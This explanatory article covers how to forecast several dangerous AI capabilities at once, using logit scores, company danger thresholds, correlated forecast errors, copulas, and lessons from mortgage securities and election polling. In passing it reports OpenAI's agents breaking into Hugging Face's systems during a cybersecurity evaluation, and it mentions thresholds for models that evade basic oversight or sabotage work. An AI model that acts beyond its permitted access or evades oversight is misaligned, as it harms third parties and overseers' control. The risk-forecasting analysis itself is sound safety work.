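# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities When Benchmark Scores Move Together

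## Benchmarks, danger thresholds and joint forecasts

Forecasters of dangerous AI capabilities estimate when AI systems will be able to do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or running AI research with little human help. Developers and governments need these estimates to have safeguards ready in time. Forecasters often study one field at a time using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which makes the separate forecasts hard to combine.

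A planner at a safety agency might have three such forecasts for the coming year, with a 20% chance that AI reaches a dangerous level in each of three fields: cybersecurity, biology and AI research. To decide how many response teams to fund, the planner also wants to know the chance that AI reaches that level in at least one field and the chance that it does so in all three.

The three separate 20% forecasts do not determine the chance that at least one field crosses its danger threshold, or the chance that all three do. Suppose that only a breakthrough in training could push any field over its threshold, that it has a 20% chance of arriving, and that it would push all three over. Then the chance of at least one crossing is 20%, and so is the chance of all three. Now suppose instead that developers can afford only one very large training run and will aim it at a single field, so that no two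 fields can cross in the same year. If each field still has a 20% chance of crossing, the chance of at least one crossing is 60% and the chance of all three is zero. The planner therefore also needs to know how the fields depend on each other. The next section works out the cases between these two extremes.

### Scores, S-curves and the logit scale

A benchmark may be a few hundred exam questions with known answers, or a set of software flaws that the model has to exploit. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model completes. The most relevant score for assessing danger is the frontier score, the best score any model has reached by a given date. It never falls, and it jumps when someone releases a better model.

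Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling, so equal gains in capability do not produce equal gains in score. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, represents the relation between capability and score as an S-curve. A model far too weak for a benchmark does no better than guessing, scoring about 0% on many tests and 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions. Once its capability roughly matches the benchmark's difficulty, its score rises with capability, at a rate that varies by benchmark. Well above that point, the score levels off near 100%.

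Evaluators can therefore use a benchmark to tell models apart only in the middle of its curve, and models now pass through the middle quickly. Epoch AI combined benchmarks so that harder tests can distinguish models that score near the top of easier ones. It estimated a capability for each of around 200 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of around 40 benchmarks. The capability is latent, meaning that analysts infer it from many scores because they can't observe it directly. Epoch AI itself calls the assumption of a single number per model over-simplified.

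The S-shape defeats anyone who extends a straight line through percentages. A benchmark that went from 50% to 90% last year is not going to 130% next year. Forecasters therefore often convert scores to the logit scale:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity inside the brackets is the odds of success on a task. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so 80% becomes 1.39. A score of 50% becomes 0, and lower scores come out negative. The scale has no floor and no ceiling. If the S-curve has the standard logistic form, the conversion also straightens it out completely:

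logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Steady growth in capability then appears as steady growth in the logit, even though the percentage rises slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5 and adds 0.41 to the logit. Adding the same 0.41 at 90% raises the score only to 93%.

The logit formula needs an adjustment for guessing, and it fails at a perfect score. On a four-option test, guessing alone scores 25% on average, so the forecaster first rescales a score of 70% to 60% (45 of the 75 points above the guessing floor), which lowers the logit from 0.85 to 0.41. Rescaling can't fix a score of 100%, because its logit is infinite. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reached that point with its model Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Forecasters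 could no longer extrapolate scores on that version of the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also had contamination concerns (the worry that a model has already seen the test problems in training), and that it built a new version from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

### Danger thresholds

A danger threshold is a capability level at which a developer or government calls for extra safeguards. The leading companies publish theirs in safety frameworks, each with its own vocabulary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories (Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement), each with two levels. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a model at Critical opens a new route without precedent. Anthropic's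 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for cybersecurity: non-novel chemical or biological weapons production, novel chemical or biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (systems that might sabotage the work people rely on them for), and automated R&D in key domains. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability Levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning R&D. In April 2026 Google added lower Tracked Capability Levels, one for CBRN weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness", the ability of a model to work out its circumstances and evade basic oversight.

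None of these thresholds is a benchmark score. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives a novice real help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic will consider its automated R&D threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Google's framework comes closest to linking test results to danger levels. For its "alert thresholds", evaluators combine test results with expert judgement to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. A planner who starts from benchmarks has to make a similar link and include its uncertainty in the forecast. A later section covers how companies have decided that a model crossed a threshold.

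The planner also has to specify which company's threshold a forecast uses, and which version. "Cyber crosses" could happen at OpenAI or Google, but Anthropic's list has no equivalent threshold. Companies also change the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel weapons, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework too. If a forecast doesn't name a version, people may later disagree about whether the event happened.

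### Marginal and joint forecasts

Each of the planner's 20% figures comes from a marginal forecast, the probability distribution for one quantity taken alone. A joint forecast is the probability distribution for several quantities together, including how they depend on each other.

Here is a small one. Over the next year the frontier score on a cyber benchmark will gain either 1 or 3 on the logit scale, and the frontier score on a biology benchmark will gain either 1 or 2. The forecaster gives these probabilities:

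| | Biology gains 1 | Biology gains 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber gains 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Cyber gains 3 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The totals are the marginal forecasts, and the four cells in the middle are the joint forecast. If the forecaster put 25% in every cell, the totals would stay the same, but the chance of a large gain on both benchmarks would drop from 40% to 25%. Readers therefore can't work out the joint forecast from the marginal forecasts alone.

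Covariance measures how much the two gains vary together. For each cell, we subtract each gain's average from its value and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products, weighted by the cell probabilities. The cyber gain averages 2 and is always 1 above or below that; the biology gain averages 1.5 and is always 0.5 above or below. The product is +0.5 in the two cells where both gains are high or both are low, which have a combined probability of 80%, and −0.5 in the other two. The covariance is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

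That figure depends on the units, so forecasters usually divide it by the product of the two standard deviations (the typical distances from the average, here 1 and 0.5). The result is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and here is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. With 25% in every cell, it would be zero. In a table this small, the totals and the correlation determine every cell. But when the quantities can take many values, two joint forecasts can have the same marginals and the same correlation and still give different probabilities that extreme gains occur together.

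### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

People who remark that benchmarks are correlated can mean three quite different things.

People who say that cyber and biology benchmark scores move together may mean that the scores are correlated across models, so that today's models that do better on the cyber benchmark also tend to do better on the biology one. They may mean that the scores are correlated over time, so that the yearly frontier scores on the two benchmarks rise together. Or they may mean that the forecast errors (the outcome minus the forecast) are correlated, so that when the cyber score comes in above its forecast, the biology score tends to as well.

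The planner needs to know how forecast errors correlate across fields. A competent forecast for a single field already includes the expected rise, so the remaining uncertainty is the size and direction of the error. If the danger threshold lies above the central forecast in all three fields, whether they cross together depends on whether the errors go in the same direction.

Most published correlations are between benchmark scores rather than forecast errors, and they can combine the trend over time with differences between models of similar age. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, computed across models, and warns that release dates push such figures up. One of the measures in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank two models that far apart in the same order. A correlation computed across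 models of very different ages therefore reflects a good deal of the time trend.

How far apart can these things come? Imagine a forecaster who predicts, each year, that the frontier score on a cyber benchmark will rise by 1.0 from its latest value on the logit scale and that the score on a biology benchmark will rise by 0.6. Each year one coin toss decides whether cyber lands 0.3 above or below its forecast, and a separate toss decides whether biology lands 0.2 above or below. The errors are independent by construction. Suppose four years go like this:

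| Year | Cyber score | Cyber error | Biology score | Biology error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | | −1.0 | |
| 1 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

Cyber scores have risen from 12% to 88% and biology scores from 27% to 80%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98, but any two quantities that both climb steadily will be highly correlated, whatever they measure. The forecast errors have a correlation of exactly zero, so a surprise in cyber gives this forecaster no information about biology. An analyst who saw only the scores would conclude that the benchmarks move almost as one, and would get the planner's question badly wrong.

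Forecast errors on two benchmarks can also move together when models' scores on them are negatively correlated. Suppose one company trains its models heavily on cybersecurity and another trains its models heavily on biology. Cyber and biology scores are then negatively correlated across models, because the models that are strong in cybersecurity are weak in biology. If a new generation of chips arrives a year early and both companies beat expectations, the frontier scores in both fields will be above forecast.

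The correlation between forecast errors therefore depends on the forecaster as much as on the benchmarks. If the forecaster in the last example had known about the chips, the forecasts would have accounted for them and would not have shared an error.

### What could move several benchmarks, and what could move one

A shared shock is a surprise that moves all the benchmarks in the same direction, and a domain shock is a surprise confined to one field. Each of the forces below could cause one or the other, but it matters for the joint forecast only to the extent that forecasters fail to anticipate it.

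Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the obvious shared driver. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with it. Investment pays for both compute and researchers, so a forecaster who models all of these separately risks counting the same surprise twice. Epoch AI also estimates that, because of better algorithms, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If that factor were three or twelve in a given year, scores on nearly every benchmark would probably reflect the change. A larger or cleaner general collection of training text and code should help in many subjects at once, while a new archive of laboratory records would mostly help in biology.

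Forecasts for several capabilities can be wrong together when the forecasting model omits a development such as test-time reasoning, in which an AI model does extra computation on a problem before answering. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning were unlocking new capabilities with less training than before. Forecasts based on training compute alone would have been too low in several fields, because reasoning is a general skill. Google similarly holds that risk assessments have to include abilities that apply across fields, such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding.

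Some shared shocks would start in one of the planner's three fields. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could speed up progress until all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Crossing the danger threshold in AI research would then make crossings in biology and cyber more likely. A shock in one field can also slow progress in the others, and this has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. The paused training was for general-purpose models, so progress in biology and AI research presumably slowed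 too. The effect on frontier scores is smaller than on OpenAI's own models, because competitors kept going.

Specialised training is the clearest source of domain shocks. Developers can tune a model to do very well on a particular benchmark without improving it in general, which Epoch AI acknowledges as a limitation of its own index. Safeguards can also cause domain shocks. On a set of tests designed to trick models into giving disallowed cyber assistance, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures will record a lower cyber score for a more capable model, and OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a restricted-access version, not the one most customers get. But safeguards may affect more than one field. A company that tightens its refusals on cyberattacks and weapons in the same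 month would lower scores on two of the planner's benchmarks without affecting the one for AI research.

Evaluation quality can also affect one benchmark or many. Leaked test questions inflate scores on one benchmark, but giving every model more time and better tools raises scores on all of them. Measurement is weaker in some fields than in others. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. If that judgement was mistaken, there would be no particular reason to expect a similar mistake about biology.

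## What shared drivers do to the chance of several crossings

Bank analysts faced a version of the planner's problem long before AI forecasters did. They had a default probability for each borrower and needed the chance that several would default together. A common approach was the one-factor model, in which each borrower is exposed to one shock shared by all and one of its own. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes this model for companies that default when their assets fall below a certain value. The same mathematics works for fields of AI capability that cross a danger threshold when progress exceeds the forecast by enough.

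### One shared shock, and one for each field

Suppose each field has one benchmark, and a known score on it marks the danger threshold. The forecaster divides each forecast error by its standard deviation, so a standardised error of +1 means the score beat its forecast by one typical miss. The model then builds each error from two parts:

error of benchmark i = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

Z is the shared shock, which has the same value for every benchmark, and εᵢ is the domain shock for benchmark i. The shocks are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of each error's variance that comes from the shared shock.

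Multiplying a shock by √ρ multiplies its variance by ρ, so the two parts have variances ρ and 1 − ρ, which add up to 1. The correlation between two errors is then the average of their product, which has four terms. Three average zero because each multiplies two independent shocks. The fourth is ρZ², which averages ρ, so every pair of errors has correlation ρ.

A benchmark's loading is how strongly it responds to the shared shock. Each benchmark here has a loading of √ρ, but loadings can also differ. The correlation between two benchmarks' errors is the product of their loadings. If cybersecurity and AI research each had a loading of 0.9 and biology had 0.5, the errors in cybersecurity and AI research would have a correlation of 0.81, and the errors in biology would have a correlation of 0.45 with each of the other two.

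Adding benchmarks doesn't remove the shared shock. If n forecast errors each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. At ρ = 0.7, the variance is 0.80 for three benchmarks and 0.703 for a hundred, so a forecaster who tracks a hundred is nearly as exposed to a general surprise as one who tracks three.

### Three thresholds at even odds

The arithmetic is simplest when each field's threshold equals its central forecast. Each field then has a 50% chance of crossing its threshold, and it crosses whenever its forecast error is positive.

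Start with two fields. Donnelly and Embrechts give a formula for Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two random draws of a pair of quantities. It is the chance that both quantities change in the same direction from one draw to the other, minus the chance that they change in opposite directions. For normal errors it equals (2/π) × arcsin(ρ), with the arcsine in radians. The difference between two normal draws is itself normal with the same correlation, so the formula also gives the chance that two errors have the same sign minus the chance that they have opposite signs. The chance of the same sign is therefore 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and half of that is the chance that both are positive:

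P(both cross) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

For three fields, add up the three single chances, subtract the three pairs and add back the triple. The chance of at least one crossing is 3/2 − 3 × P(both) + P(all). But the errors are symmetric around zero, so "none cross" is exactly as likely as "all cross", and the chance of at least one is also 1 − P(all). Setting the two expressions equal gives:

P(all three cross) = 1/8 + 3 × arcsin(ρ) / (4π)

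| ρ | None cross | Exactly one | Exactly two | All three | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 19.8% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 0.7 | 31.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| 0.9 | 39.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 39.2% | 60.8% |

A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will understate the chance of all three crossings and overstate the chance of at least one. The value 0.7 is only an illustration. Epoch AI's similar figure of 0.73 is for scores, not forecast errors.

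The planner's own forecasts were 20% for each field, so each threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the central forecast. The short formula doesn't apply in this case, but a computer can average over the possible values of Z.

| ρ | At least one | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 43.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 34.1% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Assuming independence causes a larger error here. At ρ = 0.7, all three crossings together are ten times as likely as the 0.8% the planner would get by multiplying the three 20% chances. The model can't produce the 60% chance of at least one crossing seen in the single-training-run case, because a shared shock only pushes the fields in the same direction.

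Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, valued a credit contract that pays one dollar if at least one of five companies defaults within two years. The contract was worth 58 cents if the defaults were independent and 16 cents if they were perfectly correlated, though each company's own risk of default was the same in both cases.

The expected number of crossings doesn't depend on ρ at all. It is the sum of the separate probabilities, 1.5 in the even-odds case and 0.6 in the planner's. The variance does change. If n fields each have probability p of crossing, and r is the correlation between any two crossings (each counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't), then:

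variance of the number of crossings = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With three thresholds at even odds, the variance of the number of crossings is 3/4 + 3 × arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 0.75 at ρ = 0 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.7. A planner who assumes independence would expect one or two crossings 75% of the time. At ρ = 0.7 that happens only 38% of the time. Otherwise, either none or all three of the thresholds are crossed, so hiring response teams for the average number of crossings would be a poor plan.

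The correlation r is lower than ρ, about 0.49 when ρ is 0.7 and each crossing has a 50% chance. It also depends on the time allowed. In Li's example of a married couple, both aged 50, the correlation between their deaths within one year is very small, while within a hundred years both deaths are practically certain. Li therefore modelled the dates of default instead of whether each company defaults within some fixed year. Someone forecasting AI capabilities can model crossing dates the same way, then calculate the probabilities for any horizon the planner cares about.

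### What the first crossing tells the forecaster

If each field has a 50% chance of crossing its threshold in a given year and cybersecurity crosses, the chance that biology also crosses that year is P(both) divided by 1/2, or 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. At ρ = 0.7, that is about 75%, up from 50%. If both cross, the chance for AI research rises to 83%. If cybersecurity has not crossed by the end of the year, the chance that biology crossed is only 25%. In the planner's case, a first crossing raises the second field's chance from 20% to 56%.

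These figures assume that the forecaster knows only that cyber crossed its threshold. How far cyber came in above its forecast matters more. If cyber only just reached a threshold set at its central forecast, the forecast error was zero and the chance that biology crosses stays at 50%. If cyber came in one standard deviation above its forecast, that chance rises to 84%, and at two standard deviations it rises to about 97%.

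The update also depends on which field crosses. With the unequal loadings above, if each field starts at even odds, a cyber crossing would raise the chance of a crossing in AI research to 80% but in biology only to 65%. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2024), in *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, found the same pattern in a model of the US presidential election. In late October 2024, they estimated that Kamala Harris had about the same chance (5–7%) of winning Arizona as of winning Georgia. A win in Arizona would have raised her chance in Pennsylvania from 23% to 98%, but a win in Georgia would have raised it only to 88%, because Arizona's voters moved more closely with those elsewhere.

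In the one-factor model, the first crossing is evidence about Z but has no direct effect on the other fields. The model would need an extra term if a crossing in AI research sped up work on biology, or if a crossing in cyber led to a pause. Raising ρ to represent the first effect would also make a crossing in biology a stronger predictor of one in AI research, which may be wrong.

### Copulas

So far every error has followed a bell curve. Real marginal forecasts may be lopsided, with a long tail of fast progress, and a forecaster may want to keep that shape while modeling the dependence. A copula, which is a joint distribution for percentile ranks, combines separate marginal forecasts into one joint forecast without changing their shapes.

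The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution splits up this way. Haugh (2016), in *An Introduction to Copulas*, states the theorem as:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

F is the joint forecast, which gives the chance that every quantity is at or below its stated value. F₁ to F_d are the marginal forecasts, and C is the copula. The converse of the theorem also holds, so any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint forecast. To simulate one with a Gaussian copula, the forecaster draws a set of correlated normal errors and converts each to its percentile. If the biology error is at its 90th percentile, the forecaster uses the 90th percentile of the biology forecast. Repeating this thousands of times gives the joint forecast.

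Haugh also proves that rescaling the quantities with any strictly increasing function, such as the logit, does not change their copula. A forecaster can therefore use percentages or logits and get the same copula, although the ordinary correlation will usually differ.

### When extremes come together

Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 points from each of two joint distributions with normal marginals and a correlation of about 0.7. One used a Gaussian copula and the other a Gumbel copula, which makes high outcomes more likely to occur together. Both quantities exceeded 2 standard deviations in 43 of the Gaussian draws and 70 of the Gumbel draws. Both exceeded 3 standard deviations in one Gaussian draw and five Gumbel draws.

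The coefficient of upper tail dependence measures how strongly high extremes go together. It is the limit of the chance that the second quantity lands in its top q%, given that the first landed in its own top q%, as q shrinks to zero. For a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.7, that chance is about 39% for the top 5%, 27% for the top 1% and 16% for the top 0.1%, and it keeps falling to zero. The limit is zero for any ρ below 1. A forecaster who uses a Gaussian copula is therefore treating sufficiently extreme surprises as independent, whether or not there is a reason to.

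The Student-t copula keeps them together. Haugh's recipe is to draw correlated normal errors and then divide all of them by the same random number. When that number is small, every error becomes large at once, as might happen in a year when the whole field became hard to predict. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, sets how much the divisor varies, and as ν grows the copula turns into the Gaussian one. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, give the tail-dependence coefficient:

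λ = 2 × T( −√( (ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) ) )

T is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.7, the square root is √(5 × 0.3 / 1.7) = 0.94. The chance that a t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −0.94 is 0.195, and λ is twice that, or about 0.39. Even at ρ = 0, λ is 0.08, because uncorrelated errors still share the divisor.

The choice of copula makes no difference at even odds. The Student-t copula comes from dividing Gaussian errors by a positive number, which can't change their sign, so the table for even odds holds for it too. The choice does matter at thresholds that forecasters consider remote, where a planner would least like to be surprised. If two fields each have a 1% chance of crossing, a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.7 gives a 0.27% chance that both do. A copula with strong tail dependence gives a higher chance.

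A drawback of the Student-t copula is that it treats joint leaps and joint disappointments alike. A forecaster who worries only about joint leaps could use the Gumbel copula, which has tail dependence only in the upper tail. Demarta and McNeil also built a skewed t copula, and a grouped one for quantities that don't all depend on each other in the same way. Forecasters seldom have enough data to choose among these copulas, because joint extremes are rare by definition. Election forecasters have the same difficulty when they decide how often a simulation should have large errors in every state at once.

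### The mortgage precedent

The best-known failure of a joint forecast involved the Gaussian copula. In the 2000s banks pooled mortgages and other loans into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only if enough borrowers default to wipe out the tranches below it.

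*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) illustrates this with three bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche fails if any bond defaults, the middle one if at least two default, and the senior one if all three default. If the defaults are independent, the chances of failure are 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, each tranche has a 10% chance of failure, which makes the senior tranche a hundred times riskier than it would be with independent defaults. A planner who multiplies three 20% chances together makes the same mistake as a buyer of the senior tranche who assumes the defaults are independent.

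Donnelly and Embrechts report that the three main rating agencies had all adopted the Gaussian copula by the end of 2004. House prices later fell. Coval and colleagues report that agencies downgraded 27 of 30 top-rated tranches in CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 to "junk". Journalists blamed the formula, and Li in particular.

There is a good case against the Gaussian copula, because companies default in clusters during a crisis and the formula makes extreme clusters too rare. Donnelly and Embrechts, who otherwise defend mathematical finance, call the model too simple for what it was supposed to describe. They think many companies would have avoided top-rated senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel or t copula.

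The inputs were also bad. Coval and colleagues simulated CDOs built from the middle tranches of other CDOs, a common structure at the time, and kept the Gaussian copula throughout. Raising the correlation between bond defaults from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the expected payoff on one such tranche by 25%. Raising each bond's default probability from 5% to 10% cut it by half and moved the tranche's rating from the top of the scale to below the bottom. Real inputs were wrong in the same ways. Lenders had lowered their standards, pools contained mortgages from the same regions and years, and one agency, Fitch, used a model in which house prices always rose. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) also gives anecdotal evidence that the models failed to capture economy-wide default correlation.

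On this evidence, the inputs probably did more damage than the formula, since bad inputs could make a top-rated tranche fail even with the formula unchanged. Switching to a Student-t copula would not have helped an analyst who assumed that house prices couldn't fall. A planner should therefore first check whether 20% is the right figure for each field, then examine ρ, and only then consider the tails.

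Traders had one warning sign years earlier. They could calculate the ρ implied by each tranche's market price. Every tranche of a CDO rests on the same pool of debts, so they should all have given the same ρ, but they didn't. An AI forecaster can run this check without a market by separately estimating the chance of at least one crossing and the chance of all three, then finding the ρ that fits each. If the two values are very different, the forecaster's beliefs don't fit a one-factor Gaussian model.

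### Slow and fast worlds

Such a mismatch can arise when the forecaster has distinct scenarios in mind. Suppose the coming year is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each field has an 85% chance of crossing in a fast year and a 15% chance in a slow one, and the fields are independent within each kind of year. Each field still has a 50% chance overall. The fields are correlated only because nobody knows yet which kind of year it will be.

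The chance of all three crossing is the average of 0.85³ and 0.15³, which is 30.9%. The one-factor model gave 31.0% at ρ = 0.7. After one field crosses, the chance that a second crosses rises to 74.5% in this model and 74.7% in the one-factor model. Telling the two models apart only from which thresholds were crossed each year would take a very long record.

The one-factor model and the fast-or-slow model give different results when a fast year is unlikely. If the planner's 20% forecasts include a 10% chance of a fast year in which each field crosses with probability 90%, then each field must cross with probability 12.2% in a slow year to keep the overall figure at 20%. All three fields then cross 7.5% of the time, and at least one crosses 39.1% of the time. The one-factor model needs a ρ of nearly 0.7 to match the first figure and about 0.5 to match the second, so no single ρ matches both.

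In this mixture, a first crossing raises the chance of a crossing in the second field from 20% to only 47%, because the first could easily have happened in a slow year. A second crossing makes a fast year very likely and raises the chance for the third field to 79%. In the one-factor model with ρ = 0.7, the figures are 56% and 71%. A planner who believes in the mixture should react somewhat less to the first crossing and considerably more to the second than one who uses the one-factor model.

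Li's paper contains a bare version of the idea, a copula that mixes independence with perfect dependence:

C(u, v) = (1 − w) × u × v + w × min(u, v)

Here u and v are percentile ranks and w is the weight on perfect dependence. The mixture's tail-dependence coefficient is w. With w = 0.1, a surprise in one field leaves at least a 10% chance of an equally extreme one in the other, however extreme the first is.

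A continuous shared shock is the better description when the surprise is the sum of many modest ones, such as chips arriving a little early, algorithms improving somewhat faster than usual and a few billion dollars of extra investment. Partial surprises are then normal, and a model with only two kinds of year would leave them out. A mixture is better when most of the uncertainty comes from one yes-or-no question, such as whether AI systems begin to speed up AI research substantially within the year or whether governments halt large training runs. Forecasters can also combine the two by putting a one-factor model inside each world of the mixture.

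The mixture takes more judgement, because a forecaster has to state the probability of the fast world and the chance of each crossing inside it, and may have no past fast year to learn from. In return, the planner may learn which world it is before any threshold is crossed, if the two worlds differ in some way that shows up early, such as how quickly AI systems complete research tasks inside the companies. If crossings are independent within each world, a planner who knows which world it is can treat the three fields separately again.

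## How election forecasters model errors shared across states

Forecasters of US presidential elections face the same problem as the planner, with fifty states instead of three fields. Each state has a fixed number of electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of them to the candidate who comes first there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. The forecaster has polls for each state and has to estimate the chance that a candidate wins enough states to reach 270, which depends heavily on whether polls that are wrong in Wisconsin will also be wrong in Michigan. Several forecasters have published their forecasts before the vote, in enough detail for other people to find the mistakes.

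### Why polls miss together

A poll of 800 randomly chosen people will miss the true vote share by some amount through chance. The usual margin of error, about 3.5 percentage points either way, covers only this sampling error. If polls had no other errors, a forecaster could average thirty of them and be almost exactly right.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign. Their typical error (the root mean square) was 3.5 points of vote share, about twice what the stated margins imply. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

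They then separated the error that all polls of a race had in common from the error particular to each poll. In their model, poll i of a race has an expected result pᵢ, which can differ from the true vote share v:

logit(pᵢ) = logit(v) + α + β × tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the time between the poll and the election. α and β have the same values for every poll of that race, so together they make up a common bias. The model lets individual polls scatter around pᵢ more than they would by chance alone. The common bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. When the researchers ran the model on artificial polls with no bias, it estimated a bias of about 0.2 points, so the effect is not an artifact of the method.

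If the biases follow a bell curve, these averages imply that the common part accounts for about half of the squared error in Senate polls and a little over a third in presidential polls. The errors of two polls of the same Senate race would then have a correlation of about 0.5. In the one-factor model, averaging ten such polls reduces the variance to 55% of a single poll's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%.

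Polls share a bias because pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people. They also use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected surge of young voters skews all their polls at once. Their corrections for people who don't answer are similar too, and can fail in the same way, for instance when supporters of the trailing candidate stop answering the phone. These problems also affect polls of different races. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the biases in races for different offices in the same state.

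Over the whole period, the errors centred on zero and didn't consistently favour either party. Forecasters therefore can't subtract the bias in advance and can only estimate its likely size.

### 2016 and the size of the shared error

In 2016, Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist, and Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, used much the same polls. Wang put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 98–99% for much of the last stretch of the campaign. Donald Trump's chance was 29% in FiveThirtyEight's final forecast, and 15%, 8%, 2% and under 1% in other models that *The New York Times* tracked.

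Two days before the vote, Wang (2016) explained the forecasting method in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability*. The program converted the median of recent polls in each state into a probability of winning that state, then combined the states as if they were independent. Wang then calculated the Meta-Margin, the number of points by which every poll would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. Clinton's was 2.6. Finally, Wang assumed that the polls as a whole would typically be off by less than one point, and used a Student-t distribution (3 degrees of freedom) to allow for some larger misses.

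This reduces the shared shock to a single number, and almost everything depends on it. With a Meta-Margin of 2.6, Wang's t distribution gives:

| Typical shared error, in points of margin | Chance that Clinton wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 5 | 68% |

Wang published the 95% figure in the same post and conceded that 1.1 points was the more reasonable error. On election day Wang (2016), in *Final Projections 2016*, used the 1.1-point error to give Clinton a 93% chance of winning, as her Meta-Margin had slipped to 2.2 points. Wang had written that only a five-point error would bring the odds near FiveThirtyEight's, and that the data contained no precedent for one. The next day Wang (2016), in *Looking ahead*, wrote that "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure" and reported having misjudged the correlated error by a factor of five.

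Wang got this number badly wrong partly because he confused movement over time with forecast error. He reasoned that independent errors cancel out of the Meta-Margin, so its ups and downs during the campaign would reveal the correlated error. But a bias that stays the same from June to November produces no ups and downs. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that a constant bias cancels when someone tracks changes in support. This helps a campaign tell whether it is gaining or losing support, but it also means that those changes can't be used to estimate the bias.

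Wang's other evidence was a typical miss of only 0.6 points over six presidential elections, a short record from a calm period. The larger record showed a common bias in presidential polls of 1.2 points of vote share, or 2.4 points of margin between two candidates. Some of that bias is local to each state, so the error shared by all states should be smaller, but an assumption of under one point was probably too low.

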